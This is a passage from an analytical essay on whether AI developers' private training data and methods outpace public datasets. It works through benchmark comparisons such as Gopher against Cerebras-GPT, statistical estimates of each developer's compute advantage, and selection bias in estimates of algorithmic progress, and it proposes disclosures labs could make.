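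Qwen2 and Phi-3 also show that some developers had better models than the public data could produce at this size. Microsoft's Phi-3 scored 12.5 points higher than the DCLM model on the full set of tasks. Microsoft trained the Phi models on carefully selected web pages and synthetic text, and Su and colleagues note that the company shared few details.

Su and colleagues' own comparison with Meta is better controlled, because both models had 8 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens. The NVIDIA model, trained partly on Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3 on MMLU, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3. Over all ten tests, the averages were 64.7 and 64.2, and without MMLU both models average 64.1. Judging by these tests, public web data had roughly caught up with Meta's data by the end of 2024 but had not clearly overtaken it.

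Mertens and colleagues tried to measure each developer's advantage statistically. They fitted the formula

logit(score) = constant + β log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder,

where the logit stretches scores near 0% and 100% so that they rise more evenly with compute. The score is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Dividing a developer's effect by β, which is 0.789, converts it into compute:

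advantage = 10^(developer effect / β).

The table shows the results relative to small developers. An advantage is "clear" if it is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Developer | Advantage in compute | Clear? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | No |
| Meta | 4.8× | No |
| Google | 6.2× | Yes |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0× | Yes |
| Anthropic | 8.7× | No |
| OpenAI | 10× | No |
| xAI | 13× | No |
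| 01.AI | 23× | Yes |
| Microsoft | 61× | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 62× | Yes |

The largest advantages belong to companies that released small open-weight models, not to the most secretive labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may have a large lead, but the sample includes too few of their models, and too little is known about their compute, to tell.

These figures also combine the effect of data with the effects of everything else a developer does well. If a developer trained a small model on a larger model's outputs, the formula counts only the small model's compute. Models from the same developer also varied widely in compute efficiency. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release date.

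### The Gopher dispute

DeepMind's Gopher seems to show a much larger and earlier private lead. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* claims that Gopher used about a tenth of the compute to match the HellaSwag scores of Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, two later model families trained on The Pile.

Published scores allow a rough check. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports 79.2% for the largest Gopher model, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens using 5 × 10²³ FLOP. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) reports 44.7% at 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and 51.3% at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. A straight line through these two points, plotted against the logarithm of compute, reaches 79.2% at about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 11 times Gopher's compute.

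That agrees with the claim, but the line extends to more than 200 times the compute of the largest Cerebras-GPT model. The two papers may also have scored HellaSwag differently. Its answer choices differ in length, so the score depends on whether the test software compares their total probabilities or their average probability per token. Dey and colleagues report more than one measure. A scoring difference that added 10 points to Gopher's result would account for a factor of about 7.

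Gopher's published training recipe doesn't explain the gap. Gopher uses GPT-2's architecture, changing only the normalization and the encoding of word order. Its largest model trained on only about one token per parameter, while Cerebras-GPT used the more efficient ratio of 20. The remaining explanations are better data and unpublished skill in training.

Byrnes suggested that DeepMind's much larger private collections of books and news might be the reason, but only the text used in training affects a model. Books made up 27% of Gopher's training text, or 81 billion tokens. At The Pile's share of about 15%, the largest Cerebras-GPT model trained on roughly 39 billion tokens of books. That is about half as many, and the model would have gone through The Pile's books only about one and a half times, so the size of DeepMind's book collection is a weak explanation. News may have mattered more,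 since it made up 10% of Gopher's text and The Pile has no dedicated news source.

Much of the tenfold gap may instead come from comparing Gopher with models trained on The Pile, an unsuitable public dataset. Web pages supplied 58% of Gopher's text but only 28% of The Pile, and models trained on The Pile had lower common-sense scores than models trained on C4, which was already public. Rae and colleagues also found that Gopher, GPT-3 and a third large model, Megatron-Turing, scored within 1.5 points of each other on HellaSwag, although GPT-3 used less compute than Gopher, so DeepMind had no special advantage over OpenAI on this test.

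DeepMind could settle the dispute by using the Cerebras-GPT recipe to train a model on its own dataset and comparing the result with Cerebras-GPT, which was trained on The Pile.

### Rediscovery

The Gopher paper gives direct evidence that a lab had better web data than the public did. DeepMind had assembled its dataset by November 2020. Rae and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5 GB samples, and the models trained on their filtered web pages had a lower loss on all three held-out tests than those trained on C4 or OpenWebText.

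The public series began to improve on C4 in 2023 with RefinedWeb, which used filtering rules DeepMind had published. At least part of that improvement therefore came from making public what a lab already had. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had also filtered private data with classifiers before FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline did so with public data.

Rediscovering a company's unpublished recipe inflates the measured return to research, because the open team gets credit for the whole gain while the company's failed attempts aren't counted as effort. A team that knows an approach has worked elsewhere also has less to explore. Still, open teams did more than copy, since the examples of good text that Li and colleagues chose for DCLM's classifier worked better than a set similar to GPT-3's.

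### Borrowed models

Open teams have also relied on companies' models, for example to grade text for FineWeb-Edu and to grade and rewrite text for Nemotron-CC. Su and colleagues left FineWeb-Edu's classifier out of Nemotron-CC because that classifier's use of Llama 3's grades created a licensing problem.

The effort behind these models can be much greater than the visible effort. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens took about

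6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training the Meta model used for FineWeb-Edu took roughly 50 times the compute of all the FineWeb team's experiments. Meta built the model for other purposes, so attributing all of that compute to FineWeb-Edu would be unfair, but ignoring it would also be wrong when estimating what it takes to make such a dataset from scratch.

Because r depends on how fast cumulative effort grew, leaving out effort doesn't always inflate it. If visible effort grew from 10 units to 100 while data became 6.1 times as efficient, r calculated from visible effort would be 0.79.

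| Hidden effort | Total effort | Growth | True r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 100 | 10× | 0.79 |
| Grows from 10 to 100 | 20 to 200 | 10× | 0.79 |
| Grows from 10 to 400 | 20 to 500 | 25× | 0.56 |
| Stays at 100 | 110 to 200 | 1.8× | 3.0 |

Hidden effort makes the public estimate of returns too high only if hidden effort grew faster than visible effort. Borrowed grading and rewriting models probably made the estimate too high, because they appeared only near the end of the series of datasets. If companies had instead done most of their data research before C4, the estimate would be too low.

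### Missing data and missing architecture work

The public series doesn't include the best private data, so it understates how good training data has become. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* leaves out synthetic, expert-written and newly collected text. Companies probably have some of their largest leads in this kind of text, since they spend heavily on it and publish little.

Secret architecture and optimizer work has the opposite effect on the comparison between data and recipes. Patel and Han used only published recipes, so their 3.7-fold saving leaves out any gains companies kept secret. The omission could be especially large for frontier models. Gundlach and colleagues argue that some algorithmic gains need a lot of compute and have therefore helped the biggest developers most.

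Publicly known architectures have also started to change more. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, says that core training methods and architectures stayed essentially the same between 2022 and 2024, while developers built larger models and improved their data. It then points to DeepSeek's more compact way of storing information about earlier tokens, the new design of Google's Gemma 3n and the spread of the Muon optimizer. Millidge thinks algorithms could account for more of the progress as easy improvements in data run out.

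Open-weight releases eventually make many architecture designs public, but they reveal much less about data work. For developers who release weights, the public record therefore probably omits more of the data work than of the architecture work. For fully closed labs, there is no good evidence about which omission is larger.

### When does a secret lead change the growth rate?

If a lab's unpublished data is better than public data, public datasets understate how efficient the best methods are, but they misstate the growth rate only if the lab's lead changes. Suppose public data became 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, as Patel and Han found. The table shows the lab's own efficiency gain for different leads at the start and end of that period. The last column assumes the lab's cumulative effort grew tenfold.

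| Lab's lead over public data | Lab's efficiency, 2019 | Lab's efficiency, 2025 | Lab's gain | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 3× | 3 | 36 | 12× | 1.51× | 1.08 |
| Widens from 2× to 6× | 2 | 72 | 36× | 1.82× | 1.56 |
| Narrows from 6× to 2× | 6 | 24 | 4× | 1.26× | 0.60 |

If the lab's lead stays constant, the public data gives the right growth rate even though it is a third as efficient throughout. If the lead widens, the public record understates the lab's progress. If the lead narrows because open teams are catching up, the public record overstates the lab's progress, and r can appear above 1 when the lab's own r is well below 1.

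Likewise, if the lab is always two years ahead and data improves by 1.51x a year, its lead is a constant 2.3x. That multiple would grow if progress sped up.

Data saved 12x and recipes 3.7x. By the same reasoning, a lab's two gains would be equal only if its private lead in recipes had grown 3.2 times as much as its private lead in data, or about 22% a year faster for six years. That is possible, especially if the secret methods work best in large runs, but no public evidence shows that it happened.

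Mertens and colleagues had too few models to estimate how each developer's advantage changed over time, so they can't say whether the leads widened. Nemotron-CC roughly matched Llama 3.1, which suggests that public data caught up with Meta's, but Meta was not necessarily the leader.

### Estimates that treat all labs alike

Estimates of total software progress face a related problem. The threefold annual gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 assumes equally good methods at every lab. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this can distort the result. In a simplified version that considers only the amount of training data, the true relationship is

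ln(loss) = constant − β ln(D) − β_year × year − β × ε.

D is the number of training tokens, and ε measures how much better a lab's methods are than the average for that year. The annual rate of progress is β_year/β. Researchers can't observe ε, so they estimate the formula without it.

If labs with better methods also train on more data, the estimate attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the data. Extra data then looks more valuable than it is (β is too high), and progress looks too slow. If labs with better methods use less data, perhaps because they can lead the market without it, both errors reverse and progress looks too fast.

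Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how widely the quality of methods varies, which Whitfill had to assume.

One comparison suggests that the 2024 study's estimate of progress is too high. The study found a β of about 0.04, while experiments that kept the methods fixed found about 0.37. If selection alone caused that difference, the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and an estimated threefold annual gain would be only about 13%. Whitfill presents this as a first pass and notes that the results could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset. Anson Ho, its first author, has since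 written for Epoch AI that the assumption of equal software quality is "clearly false" and that Whitfill's criticism is potentially devastating.

Mertens and colleagues' formula avoids part of the problem by including developer effects. It implies that methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last of the study's three periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart. This is about 3.5x a year, close to the 2024 estimate. But the same calculation for the major developers alone gives only 2.2x over the same span, or 1.6x a year, and that estimate is too noisy to rule out zero progress.

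Comparing models from one company removes the differences between companies. Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b performs substantially better on MMLU than GPT-3 with about the same training compute, which implies that efficiency improved 2x to 5x a year. A single pair of models is still weak evidence, because efficiency varies so much within a company. A 41-fold difference in efficiency unrelated to progress, spread over five years, would change the estimated annual rate by a factor of about 2. The comparison also can't separate the effect of OpenAI's data from that of its training recipe.

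### What could labs disclose?

Labs could provide much better evidence without releasing their datasets. The most useful disclosure would be the score of a model trained on a lab's private data with a standard public recipe. At $3 per H100 hour, DCLM's smallest test would cost about $80 and its 6.9-billion-parameter test about $11,000. A lab that ran these tests on its datasets from several years would show whether its lead over public data was growing.

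A second set of runs could train the lab's private recipes on a public dataset such as DCLM-Baseline. Together, the two sets would separate the effect of the data from the effect of the recipes, as Patel and Han did for public methods. Some runs would have to be large, because small ones can miss gains that depend on scale. An outside evaluator could check for leaked questions and choose the benchmarks in advance, so that the lab couldn't select flattering results.

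To estimate r, researchers would also need yearly totals of staff time and experimental compute, including failed projects, with data research and recipe research counted separately. They could use records of which models graded or rewrote each dataset to determine how much of the work came from elsewhere.

For estimates based on released models, Whitfill recommends experiments that vary compute or methods independently. A lab could train models of several sizes with the same data and recipe and publish the compute and scores. Researchers could then measure the benefit of extra compute without confusing it with the skill of the labs that have the most compute.
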